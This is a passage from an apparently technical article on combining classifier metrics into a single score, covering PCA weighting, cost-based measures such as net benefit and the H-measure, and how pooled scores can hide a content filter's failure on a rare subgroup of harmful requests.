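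Some of the agreement between measures is arithmetic. *Analysis of classification metric behaviour under class imbalance* (van Zyl and Engelbrecht, 2025) points out that once a test set has fixed numbers of positives and negatives, only two of the four counts in the confusion matrix can vary freely. Recall and the false-positive rate then determine every measure in the decision family. Ten such measures contain no more information about a model than those two rates, so strong correlations among the ten don't show that they all reflect the same underlying quality.

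### How PCA turns measures into a score

PCA starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each measure, all calculated on the same test set.

1. Reverse any measure for which lower is better, for example by using 1 − Brier score.
2. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a square matrix, R.
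4. Find the weights that give the weighted sum of the columns its largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.
5. Multiply each model's standardized values by the weights and add them up. This is the model's score on the first principal component.
6. Divide the variance of the scores by the number of measures. This gives the share of the total variance that the component holds.

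Step 4 has an exact solution. If w is the list of weights, the variance of the weighted sum is wᵀRw. Maximizing it while keeping the squared weights at a total of 1 leads to the equation

R w = λ w

A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of R, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the variance of the weighted sum equals λ, so the best weights are those with the largest eigenvalue. Reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally valid solution, so the analyst picks the version in which better models score higher.

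Suppose that accuracy and F1 correlate at 0.95 across forty versions of a filter, and that each correlates at 0.70 with AUC. These figures are close to what Ferri and colleagues found. Accuracy and F1 have the same correlations, so they get the same weight, a, while AUC gets weight b. The equation becomes

1.95a + 0.70b = λa

1.40a + b = λb

The largest solution is λ = 2.573, with weights of 0.598 for accuracy, 0.598 for F1 and 0.533 for AUC. This component explains 2.573/3, or 86 per cent, of the variance. AUC has 31 per cent of the total weight.

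The next table gives invented results for two of the forty versions. Kappa is included for later.

| | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the forty versions | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Version 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Version 23 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Version 7 is one standard deviation above the mean on accuracy and F1 and one below it on AUC, so it scores 0.598 + 0.598 − 0.533 = 0.66. Version 23 is average on accuracy and F1 and two standard deviations above the mean on AUC, so it scores 2 × 0.533 = 1.07 and ranks higher.

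Most of the remaining 14 per cent of the variance (12.6 per cent of the total) belongs to a second component that contrasts AUC with the other two measures. A version that ranks requests well but has a badly chosen threshold would stand out on this component, and the first component alone would not reveal it.

Step 2 is also a choice that affects the weights. Without it, the measure with the widest spread dominates. In this example, F1 has five times the standard deviation of the other two measures, so PCA on the raw values would give it a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.19 for accuracy and 0.14 for AUC.

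### How factor analysis differs

PCA summarizes all the variance in the table. Factor analysis assumes that a hidden factor causes the measures to vary together and that each measure also has variance of its own, which has nothing to do with the factor. For one factor and standardized measures, the model is

measure = loading × factor + unique part

The correlation between two measures is then the product of their loadings. For the forty versions, loadings of 0.975 for both accuracy and F1 and 0.718 for AUC reproduce all three correlations. The factor accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in accuracy and in F1 but only 52 per cent in AUC.

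A common method of estimating the factor weights each measure by its loading divided by its unique variance. The weights are 19.5 each for accuracy and F1 and 1.5 for AUC, so AUC gets under 4 per cent of the total weight, whereas PCA gave it 31 per cent from the same three correlations. Factor analysis treats AUC as a poor indicator of whatever accuracy and F1 have in common. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to measure that common factor, but it makes little sense if the evaluator included AUC because it adds something that accuracy and F1 lack.

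The same thing happens with real indices. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, works through an index of technological achievement with eight indicators for 23 countries. The indicator for university education gets a weight of 0.16 when the analyst extracts the factors by principal components and 0.02 by maximum likelihood, another standard method. The weight for telephones rises from 0.08 to 0.15. An analyst who uses statistics to avoid choosing weights still has to choose a method, and that choice can change a weight eightfold.

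### Near-duplicate measures

Suppose the evaluator adds kappa to the table for the forty versions. Kappa correlates at 0.95 with accuracy and F1 and at 0.70 with AUC, so it adds hardly any information. The weights become 0.519 each for accuracy, F1 and kappa and 0.438 for AUC, whose share of the total weight falls from 31 to 22 per cent. The first component's share of the variance rises slightly, from 86 to 87 per cent, which the evaluator could mistake for an improvement.

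Version 7 is one standard deviation above the mean on kappa, and its score rises to 3 × 0.519 − 0.438 = 1.12. Version 23 is average on kappa, and its score falls to 2 × 0.438 = 0.88. Adding kappa has reversed the order of the two versions, although neither has changed. With a plain average of the standardized measures, version 23 would have led by 0.67 to 0.33 before kappa was added, and the two would have tied at 0.50 afterwards. PCA is a little more sensitive to duplicates than the plain average, because each extra copy also strengthens the pattern that determines the weights.

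The averaged correlations from Ferri and colleagues show the same tendency. For six of their measures (accuracy, kappa, F-measure, AUC, Brier score and log loss), the first component accounts for 79 per cent of the variance. Accuracy, kappa and the F-measure together get 54 per cent of the weight, and log loss gets 12 per cent. A different list of six would give different weights, so PCA moves the subjective choice from the weights to the list of measures instead of removing it, as it was supposed to.

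Index builders call this problem double counting. The OECD handbook describes analysts who test for correlation and then drop one of two similar indicators or reduce its weight, but it warns against doing this mechanically. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, yet they may describe different things. Whether two measures are duplicates depends on their meaning as well as their correlation. Accuracy and kappa on a single test set are fairly clearly duplicates, but an evaluator would still want recall on each of two languages even if the two correlated just as strongly.

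The handbook's procedure keeps several factors instead of only the first component, rotates them so that each indicator belongs mainly to one, and then combines the resulting groups. This can stop a large group of similar indicators from dominating the score. But a common rule is to keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, and in the example with kappa the second eigenvalue is 0.41. An analyst who followed that rule would keep one component, and AUC's share would stay at 22 per cent.

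### Variance is not importance

PCA gives a large weight to a measure that varies along with the others. An evaluator who asks whether a filter is safe to use wants a large weight on measures where a low value does harm, and the correlation matrix does not show which measures those are. According to the OECD handbook, PCA weights in any index correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure their theoretical importance.

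The trade-offs between measures come from how much the models' scores vary on each measure. Each weight applies to a standardized value, so its effect on the original scale is the weight divided by the standard deviation. For the forty versions, that is 0.598/0.01 = 59.8 for accuracy and 0.598/0.05 = 12.0 for F1. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy therefore offsets a loss of five points in F1, only because these versions differed less in accuracy than in F1.

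*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) compares many measures with a score based on the costs of errors. It finds that recall and F1 agree strongly with that score for some combinations of class balance and costs and disagree strongly for others. Two evaluators with the same table of measures but different error costs should therefore sometimes rank the models differently, but PCA gives both the same ranking.

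The consequences are worst for measures that describe a subgroup. Suppose the evaluator adds recall on harmful requests in a rare language as a fourth column, alongside accuracy, F1 and AUC. These requests are so few that they barely affect the overall measures, and recall on them is uncorrelated with the other three columns across the forty versions. The first eigenvector is then (0.598, 0.598, 0.533, 0). Recall on the rare language has no weight, so it could fall from 0.90 to 0.10 in any one version without changing that version's score under these weights.

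The OECD handbook lists as a weakness of principal component analysis that it minimizes the contribution of indicators that do not move with the others. This is a serious fault in a validation score, because a measure that doesn't move with the others can't be predicted from them. An analyst could keep a second component, which in this case would be the rare-language recall itself, but would then have two scores to report.

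A weight can also be negative. Suppose the versions with the best overall results do somewhat worse on the rare language, perhaps because their developers mostly added English training examples, and recall on that language correlates at −0.30 with each of the other measures. The weights are now 0.57 for accuracy and F1, 0.51 for AUC and −0.29 for rare-language recall. If that recall has a standard deviation of 0.10, a version whose recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60 gains almost 0.6 points on the composite if its other measures stay the same.

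An attentive analyst would notice the minus sign and might set the weight to zero or choose a positive one. Either correction would be sensible, but the analyst would then be choosing the weights by judgement after all. The minus sign would be easy to miss in a table with thirty columns or in a program that calculates the score automatically.

### The score depends on which models are compared

Standardized values are relative to the other models in the table, so the average PCA score is always 0. A pass mark of 0 would therefore pass some models even if all were dangerous, and fail some even if all were excellent.

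Version 7 scored 0.66 among the original forty. Suppose that a year later the company compares it with a better batch, whose means are 0.96 for accuracy, 0.80 for F1 and 0.96 for AUC, with the same standard deviations and correlations as before. Version 7's behaviour hasn't changed, but it is now average on accuracy and F1 and two standard deviations below the mean on AUC, so its score falls to −1.07.

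The weights also depend on which models are in the table. Including some very poor models tends to produce strong correlations between the measures, because those models do badly on all of them. If the evaluator discards the weak models before choosing between the serious candidates, the correlations are usually lower. Suppose that the correlation of AUC with accuracy and F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.20 among the remaining models, while accuracy and F1 still correlate at 0.95. AUC's share of the weight then drops from 31 to 16 per cent.

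The weights are unreliable when they are estimated from few models. With forty models, an estimated correlation of 0.70 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.83, and over that range AUC's share of the weight runs from 27 to 32 per cent. With only eight models, the number that Akshay and colleagues trained on most of their data sets, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.94, and AUC's share could be anywhere from zero to a third. The OECD handbook advises against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators.

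Pooling results from several test sets to get more rows creates another problem, because F1 and the Matthews coefficient fall when positives become rarer, as they did for filter A. Kappa also falls, from 0.700 to 0.014 in a constructed example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026). In a table that pooled such results, these three measures would correlate strongly even if every row described the same classifier, and the first component would mostly reflect how common positives were in each test set. In their sensitivity analysis, van Zyl and Engelbrecht found most classification measures to be highly sensitive to class imbalance, which suggests that this risk is general.

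Someone who needs a fixed pass mark can freeze the means, standard deviations and weights from one reference set of models. For the forty versions, the score becomes

59.8 × (accuracy − 0.95) + 12.0 × (F1 − 0.75) + 53.3 × (AUC − 0.95)

This formula gives the same result for the same measured values whatever other models exist, so a regulator or a company could set a threshold on it. But it is now a fixed weighted sum like those in the previous section. Its weights of 59.8 and 12.0 are based on how forty old filters varied, which is a weak reason for deciding how far high accuracy should make up for a low F1.

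*Performance measures fusion for experimental comparison of methods for multi-label classification* (Eftimov and Kocev, 2019) compares 12 methods for problems where an item can belong to several classes at once, using 16 measures and 11 data sets. Instead of PCA, it uses multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of techniques for ranking options on several criteria. It ranks the methods separately for each data set, which avoids mixing test sets. But a ranking is also relative, so a buyer can see which of the 12 methods came first but not whether any of them is good enough.

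### What happens when there is an outcome to check against

Evaluators can rarely check a composite of performance measures against anything other than the measures themselves. Medical researchers can check a composite of blood tests against what happened to the patients, and two studies from 2026 compared PCA scores with simpler alternatives in this way. These studies use the same arithmetic but are only analogies, because they combine predictors of an outcome rather than measures of a classifier's performance.

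*Comparative associative and discriminative value of inflammatory, coagulation, hypoxia–perfusion, and electrolyte–metabolic indices* (Lv, Hu and Bao, 2026) studied 438 people hospitalized with acute pancreatitis, of whom 54 developed respiratory failure or died of respiratory causes. The researchers combined routine blood tests into indices, such as an inflammation index that added three standardized markers with equal weights. When they used PCA weights instead, the inflammation index correlated at 0.970 with the equal-weight version, and the index of electrolyte disturbance at 0.987. The model that used the indices to predict respiratory failure had an AUC of 0.748 with PCA weights and 0.741 with equal weights. The researchers kept the equal weights because these were simpler and easier to interpret.

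This is expected when the columns all correlate positively. If every pair has the same correlation, the PCA weights are exactly equal. Even for the forty filters, where the correlations range from 0.70 to 0.95, the PCA score correlates at 0.9998 with a plain average of the three standardized measures. PCA differs noticeably from the plain average mainly when a column correlates weakly with the rest, and then it reduces that column's weight. In a safety evaluation, PCA will therefore probably produce either nearly the same score as an average or one that gives less weight to the most informative column.

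Rokicki, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Inflammation–Haemostasis Panel in Transvenous Lead Extraction*, examined 54 operations to remove the leads of pacemakers and similar devices, half of them because of infection. They combined eight blood measurements by PCA. The first component explained only 32.6 per cent of the variance and separated infected from uninfected cases with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation. With so few operations the difference could easily be chance, but the composite showed no advantage over C-reactive protein alone.

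The weights in that study also show double counting. The two largest, 0.53 and 0.51, belonged to prothrombin time and the international normalized ratio, which is prothrombin time converted to a standard scale. The squares of the eight weights add up to 1, and these two measurements account for 54 per cent of that total. The component therefore mostly described how fast the patients' blood clotted, although the question was about infection. Removing the normalized ratio did not help (the component's AUC was then 0.64), because the largest source of variation among these patients still had little to do with infection.

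### Single scores built from many benchmarks

Researchers also use PCA to summarize the general ability of AI models. Each row is then a model and each column its results on a different benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems or programming tasks. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied PCA to language models' benchmark results and used the leading components as measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI, also combines many benchmark results into one number, but it uses a different statistical model. That model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each AI model, so the index can compare AI models that have not all taken the same tests. Benchmarks are separate tests with different questions, so a strong shared component is some evidence of a general ability, whereas accuracy, F1 and kappa correlate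 partly because they are calculated from the same few counts. A capability index is meant to track general progress, and it can still do so when a model is unusually weak on one benchmark. But a validation score is supposed to help someone decide whether a classifier is fit for a particular job, and a weak result on a single measure may be reason enough to reject it.

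## Do the costs of errors give a better basis for a single score?

Decision theory offers a reason for the weights that the formulas and PCA lacked. People use a classifier to make decisions, and wrong decisions have costs, so a single number has a clear meaning if it is the expected cost of using the classifier. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

Expected cost per item = prevalence × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

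The two costs can be in any unit, such as money or staff hours, as long as it is the same for both. When they add up to 1, *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) calls the result the weighted error rate.

Suppose the operator of filter A raises its threshold. On the same 10,000 requests, misses rise from 64 to 120 and false alarms fall from 180 to 60. The last three rows of the table show the total cost when each false alarm counts as 1.

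| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.873 | 0.898 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.958 | 0.937 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 244 | 180 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 500 | 660 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 1,460 | 2,460 |

The stricter threshold avoids 120 false alarms but adds 56 misses, so the original threshold has the lower total cost if a miss costs more than 120/56, or about 2.14, times as much as a false alarm. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all higher at the stricter threshold, whatever the costs are. Balanced accuracy is higher at the original threshold, but it doesn't take the actual costs into account either. It gives a miss the same weight as nine false alarms only because this test set has nine harmless requests for every harmful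 one.

The break-even point also depends on prevalence. If only 1 per cent of requests are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the stricter threshold avoids 132 false alarms per 10,000 requests and adds 5.6 misses. The original threshold is then better only if a miss is more than 23.6 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is ten times as bad should therefore use the original threshold at the higher prevalence and the stricter one at the lower.

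Correct decisions can have costs too. Hand and two co-authors describe a measure for card fraud that includes the bank's cost of investigating every flagged transaction, fraudulent or not. A moderator who has to read everything filter A flags would do 1,116 reviews at the original threshold and 940 at the stricter one. If each review costs 1, the break-even cost of a miss rises from 2.14 to 3.14.

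### Net benefit

Medical researchers often express the same idea as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced. It starts from the probability at which a user would just be willing to act. Flagging a request with a probability p of being harmful is worthwhile if p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The cut-off is therefore

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

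and the net benefit is

Net benefit = TP / all items − (FP / all items) × t / (1 − t)

If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, t is 1/6 and each false alarm cancels a fifth of a true positive. Filter A then has a net benefit of 0.0936 − 0.0036 = 0.0900 at its original threshold and 0.0868 at the stricter one. The difference of 0.0032 is equivalent to catching 32 more harmful requests per 10,000 requests with no extra false alarms. Filter A is clearly better than flagging nothing, which has a net benefit of 0, or flagging everything, which has a net benefit of −0.08.

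Net benefit ranks classifiers on a given test set in the same order as expected cost, because it equals prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to the cost of a miss. Its advantages are that its unit is easier to understand and that zero means the classifier is no better than doing nothing.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs t. The classifier flags every item whose predicted probability exceeds t, so calibration matters. The earlier filter that gave 0.4 to every harmful request and 0.2 to every harmless one had an AUC of 1. A user who considers the two errors equally serious has a cut-off of 0.5, so this filter flags nothing and its net benefit is 0. If half the requests are harmful, a filter that flagged all of them and nothing else would have a net benefit of 0.5.

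### Why proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

The costs of errors explain why the Brier score and log loss, the strictly proper measures introduced in the first section, give the best expected score only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

If we scale the two costs to add up to 1, the best cut-off equals the cost of a false alarm, c. Suppose a request has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, but the filter reports 0.1. Users with a cut-off below 0.1 flag it either way, and users with a cut-off above 0.3 let it pass either way. Users with a cut-off in between let it pass when they should have flagged it, so the false report makes some decisions worse and none better.

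Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, turn this into a short proof. Let η be the true probability, q the reported one and w(c) the weight on each possible cost. The expected loss is

(1 − η) × ∫ c w(c) dc from 0 to q + η × ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc from q to 1

Its derivative with respect to q is (q − η) × w(q). If all the weights are positive, the loss falls until q reaches η and rises afterwards, so the honest report, q = η, gives the lowest loss whatever the shape of w.

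This loss is exactly half the expected Brier score when every value of c has equal weight, and it is the log loss when the weights are 1/[c(1 − c)], which grow without limit near 0 and 1. According to Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Buja and colleagues showed in 2005 that these and other proper scoring rules are averages over different distributions of costs.

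Choosing between the Brier score and log loss therefore also means choosing which costs matter. Log loss gives great weight to users for whom one error is thousands of times worse than the other, which is why a confident mistake adds so much to it. Neither weighting necessarily suits a particular filter. If a miss is always between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, only cut-offs from about 0.05 to 0.17 matter, but the Brier score puts 88 per cent of its weight on cut-offs outside that range.

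### Does the AUC assume different costs for different classifiers?

Users can calculate the AUC without specifying the costs of errors, which is part of its appeal. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it still involves assumptions about those costs, and that these assumptions differ between the classifiers being compared.

He assumes the user doesn't yet know the costs of errors but will choose the lowest-cost threshold after learning them. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution for c, finds the lowest possible cost at each value of c, and averages these costs over the distribution. For a calibrated classifier, the lowest-cost threshold equals c, so a distribution over c is also a distribution over thresholds.

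Now suppose the evaluator uses the distribution of the classifier's own scores. Calibration means that a share c of the items with score c are positive. The average cost then reduces to prevalence × (1 − prevalence) multiplied by the sum of two probabilities. The first is the chance that a random negative scores above a threshold taken from a random positive, and the second is the chance that a random positive scores below a threshold taken from a random negative. Both describe a pair in the wrong order, so each equals 1 − AUC:

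Average lowest cost = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)

Ranking classifiers by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average cost. But the weights in the average depend on each classifier's own distribution of scores. If one filter's scores cluster around 0.05, its AUC mostly reflects cases where a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. If another's cluster around 0.4, its AUC mostly reflects cases where a miss counts 1.5 times as much. Yet the harm done by a missed request doesn't depend on which filter missed it. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

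F1 has a similar fault. It equals a weighted average of recall and precision, with weights proportional to the number of actual positives in the test set and the number of flagged items. For filter A, recall has 47 per cent of the weight at the original threshold and 52 per cent at the stricter one, so the weights change with the classifier's behaviour. The implied costs of errors change too. On a fixed test set, one more miss lowers F1 by about (2 − F1)/F1 times as much as one more false alarm. A miss therefore counts as 1.26 false alarms when F1 is 0.885 and as 3 when it is 0.5. The relative weight of a miss falls as F1 rises, for reasons unrelated to the harm it causes.

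### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to use one distribution of costs for every classifier. The H-measure is

H = 1 − (average lowest cost of the classifier) / (average lowest cost of a classifier that can't separate the classes)

H runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the avoidable cost that the classifier removes. Hand recommends choosing the distribution based on knowledge of the problem, and reporting H with a standard distribution as well so that researchers can compare results. His standard was the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks where the two errors are equally costly.

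That default suits few safety filters, because it gives only 7 per cent of the weight to cases where a miss costs more than five times as much as a false alarm. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) changed it after hearing from users with very unbalanced data, including one whose items were only 0.032 per cent positive. They point out that a bank loses little more than the price of a phone call when it queries a legitimate card payment, but may lose thousands of dollars when it misses a fraud. Their new default, Beta(1 + prevalence, 2 − prevalence), peaks where c equals the prevalence. When the classes are equal in size, this formula gives Beta(1.5,1.5), which is flatter than the Beta(2,2) they say it reduces to.

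If filter A's operator can use either of its two thresholds, or flag everything, or flag nothing, H is 0.83 with the old default and 0.85 with the new one. The new default puts about 25 per cent of the weight on cases where a miss costs more than five false alarms. That is more plausible than the old default's weighting, but it still derives costs from prevalence, even though a request for help with a poison doesn't become ten times as harmful when such requests become ten times rarer.

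### The reply from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri

Hand's derivation assumes that users always find the threshold that minimizes the cost of errors. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri consider this assumption too optimistic in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). Users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data.

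They assume instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen test item and that every cost is equally likely. The expected cost is again a linear function of the AUC, and the distributions no longer depend on the classifier. Under these assumptions, the AUC is a rescaled average of balanced accuracy over all cut points. The six-item example from the first section has seven cut points, counting those that flag everything or nothing. The balanced accuracies are 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 2/3, 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 2/3. Their formula also gives 2/3 from the AUC of 8/9.

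This answers the charge of incoherence, but it assumes a user who picks thresholds at random. Even with a perfect ranking, that user has an expected cost of 1/4, on a scale where the worst ranking has 3/4. An operator who knows that misses are serious wouldn't choose a threshold this way.

In a later paper, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) concede that the AUC is coherent in a more realistic case, where an operator can investigate only a fixed share of all items but does not yet know that share. Such limits arise in medical screening or in a fraud team with limited staff, and they mean that the threshold has to differ between classifiers. But using the AUC assumes that every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, which they think is almost never appropriate. If a moderation team knows that it can read 200 requests a day, recall among the top 200 is more useful than the AUC.

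The 2012 paper by Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors shows how much depends on the method of choosing thresholds. They tested two models on one data set and calculated each model's expected cost, treating all values of c as equally likely.

| | Naive Bayes model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
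| Expected cost, threshold set equal to the cost share | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost, share of items in one class set equal to the cost share | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks items better but gives worse probabilities, so it has the higher cost for someone who uses its probabilities as given and the lower cost for someone who uses only its ranking. The second row of costs equals the Brier scores, as the theory of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues predicts. They also point out that Hand objected to the AUC only for users who choose the threshold with the lowest cost, though he is commonly misread as claiming that it was flawed for every purpose.

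Flach and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the H-measure's default, Beta(2,2). They show that H is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that the default is no less arbitrary than treating all costs as equally likely. Hand himself had called the choice arbitrary. This objection does not refute his principle that the costs should be the same for every classifier, but the actual costs cannot be known from any default.

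### What if nobody knows or agrees on the costs?

Hand considers the costs of errors very hard to determine, even in finance, where one might expect clear figures. This is a serious objection to expected cost as a single score. But evaluators often don't need exact costs. To choose between filter A's two thresholds at a prevalence of 0.10, they need to know only whether a miss is more than 2.14 times as bad as a false alarm. If estimates of that ratio run from 5 to 50, everyone should choose the original threshold. At a prevalence of 0.01, the break-even ratio is 23.6, which lies inside that range, so the choice depends on the estimate and somebody has to resolve the disagreement.

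When both prevalence and costs are uncertain, a cost curve combines them. Drummond and Holte, who introduced it, plot

Normalized cost = z × (1 − recall) + (1 − z) × false-positive rate

where z is the share of the total weight that falls on misses:

z = prevalence × cost of a miss / [prevalence × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm]

Each threshold is a straight line on this plot. Filter A's original threshold runs from 0.020 at z = 0 to 0.064 at z = 1, and the stricter one runs from 0.007 to 0.120. The two lines cross at z = 0.19, which corresponds to both break-even points above. If a miss costs five false alarms, z is 0.36 at a prevalence of 0.10 and 0.05 at a prevalence of 0.01, so the two cases fall on opposite sides of the crossing. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) describes ROC curves and cost curves as two ways of finding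 thresholds that suit the conditions of use.

Averaging over a range of costs, as the H-measure does, produces one number but discards the crossing point. This is reasonable when the costs will vary from one use to another, but less so when two groups disagree about the costs, because the average may match neither group's view and hides that they would choose different classifiers.

A more cautious rule is to choose a classifier only if it is at least as good as its rival in both recall and false-positive rate at every threshold that might be used. The choice then holds whatever costs are assigned to the errors. But few comparisons meet this condition. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues on ten data sets, in which one classifier was better than all the others along the whole ROC curve on only one data set. He adds that developers usually improve classifiers in small steps,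 so they tend to compare similar models whose curves are likely to cross.

### Testing several measures jointly

Someone who doesn't want to combine the errors can still ask whether two classifiers differ. Yıldız and Alpaydın (2014), in *Multivariate Comparison of Classification Algorithms*, use Hotelling's test, which extends the paired t-test to several measures. Both algorithms train and are tested on the same k folds of the data. For each fold, the researchers list the differences between the algorithms on every measure, and then calculate

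T² = k × d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

where d̄ is the list of average differences and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances. A large T² means that the average differences are too far from zero to be likely by chance.

Suppose that over ten folds, one filter averages three more misses and three fewer false alarms per fold than another. The average total number of errors is the same, so a test on accuracy finds no difference. If each difference has a standard deviation of 5, a separate t-test on either gives a statistic of 1.90, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. But if the two differences have a correlation of 0.5 across folds, the joint test's statistic, T², is 14.4, above the critical value of 10.0, so the joint test detects that the filters differ in the kinds of error they make.

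Yıldız and Alpaydın compared every pair of seven algorithms on four biological data sets and repeated the process ten times, for 840 comparisons.

| Test on one measure | Joint test on | Only the joint test found a difference | Only the single test found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Recall and false-positive rate | 14.75% | 1.52% |
| F1 | Precision and recall | 24.07% | 1.69% |

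In one pair of classifiers with similar error rates, the support vector machine had more false positives and the quadratic discriminant classifier had more misses. The percentages are less certain than they look, because the ten repetitions used the same data and the folds shared most of their training items. Nobody knows which differences are real, so a higher rate of positive findings does not prove that a test is better. Still, the imbalance between the last two columns is large, and simple arithmetic explains it.

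The user can't tell from a significant result which classifier to choose. Yıldız and Alpaydın object that two classifiers with different errors can also have the same expected cost, but if the costs are right, the user has no reason to prefer either. They also use the data to find the weighted sum of the four counts that best separates a set of algorithms. Like the PCA weights in the previous section, these weights reflect how the algorithms differ, not how much each error matters.

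### Matching the measure to the aim

Hand and colleagues argue that no measure is best in general, and that researchers too often pick one because others in their field use it. They list 26 measures that apply at a single threshold and check whether each one allows for costs, uses all four counts, treats the classes alike and has a real-world meaning. Only the weighted error rate and the weighted version of F1 allow for costs. They class F1 as a "pragmatic" measure because the harmonic mean of two probabilities isn't the probability of anything.

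None of these properties is always desirable. A search engine may correctly ignore billions of irrelevant pages, and a measure of its quality shouldn't count them. They therefore ask researchers to state the aim and its constraints, report how they chose the measure and explain why it fits. They see little value in experiments that compare measures by their correlations, such as the one by Ferri and colleagues, because agreement between two measures doesn't show that either suits the task.

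*Metrics Reloaded*, a 2024 framework from an international group of image analysis researchers, turns this advice into a procedure. Users first describe their problem in a "fingerprint" of features such as class imbalance and unequal costs of errors, and the framework then guides them to suitable measures.

For medical prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. They advise against F1, which is neither proper nor based on the costs of errors. Including the AUC doesn't conflict with Hand's argument, because they use it to describe discrimination and rely on net benefit to judge decisions. A hospital that followed their advice would have a single number, the net benefit, for each cut-off a doctor might use, and would still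 see calibration and discrimination separately.

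## How can a high overall score hide a failing subgroup?

Filter A's test set contains 1,000 harmful requests, and all the measures so far have treated them alike. Suppose 950 are of a common kind, such as requests for help with harassment, and 50 are of a rare kind, such as requests for help forging prescriptions. Filter A catches 931 of the common kind but only 5 of the rare kind. A rival, Filter B, wrongly flags 180 harmless requests, the same number as Filter A, but it catches 874 of the common kind and 45 of the rare kind.

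| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Recall | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| Precision | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| F1 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| Recall on the common kind | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Recall on the rare kind | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Filter A does better than filter B on all five pooled measures, but it misses 90 per cent of the rare kind, while filter B misses only 10 per cent.

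Filter A still has the lower expected cost if every miss has the same cost, whatever it is, because the two filters have the same number of false alarms and filter A has 64 misses against filter B's 81. The ranking can change only if the evaluator assigns different costs to common and rare misses. Filter A misses 19 common requests and 45 rare ones, and filter B misses 76 common and 5 rare ones. Filter B therefore has the lower expected cost if a rare miss is more than 57/40, or about 1.43, times as bad as a common one.

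### Why a composite of pooled measures cannot help

If a composite rises whenever one of its measures rises and the others stay the same, it must rank filter A first when filter A is ahead on every measure. This holds for any positive weights, and whether the composite is an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or the area of a polygon. PCA sometimes produces a negative weight, which could reverse the order, but nobody would want a score that falls as recall rises.

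A confusion matrix doesn't record which subgroup each error came from, so the problem arises before anyone combines the measures. Filter A's matrix would be the same if its 64 misses were 61 common requests and 3 rare ones, so no score calculated from its four counts can show which kind of request the filter fails on.

A composite could include the AUC or the Brier score, but these could favour either filter A or filter B, because evaluators normally calculate them over the whole test set too.

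The argument doesn't apply to composites that include subgroup measures. An evaluator who has labelled the rare kind can average F1 with recall on that kind, which gives 0.49 for filter A and 0.89 for filter B. In a weighted average, putting just 2 per cent on rare-kind recall is enough to rank filter B first. The evaluator still has to know that the rare kind exists and choose the weight, since PCA may set it to zero. Researchers have developed methods for searching for unlabelled groups, and scores based on the worst group, but both need more than the pooled results.

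### How little a small group can change the average

Overall recall is an average of the recalls in each group, weighted by the group's share of the positives:

Overall recall = Σ (group's share of all positives) × (recall in the group)

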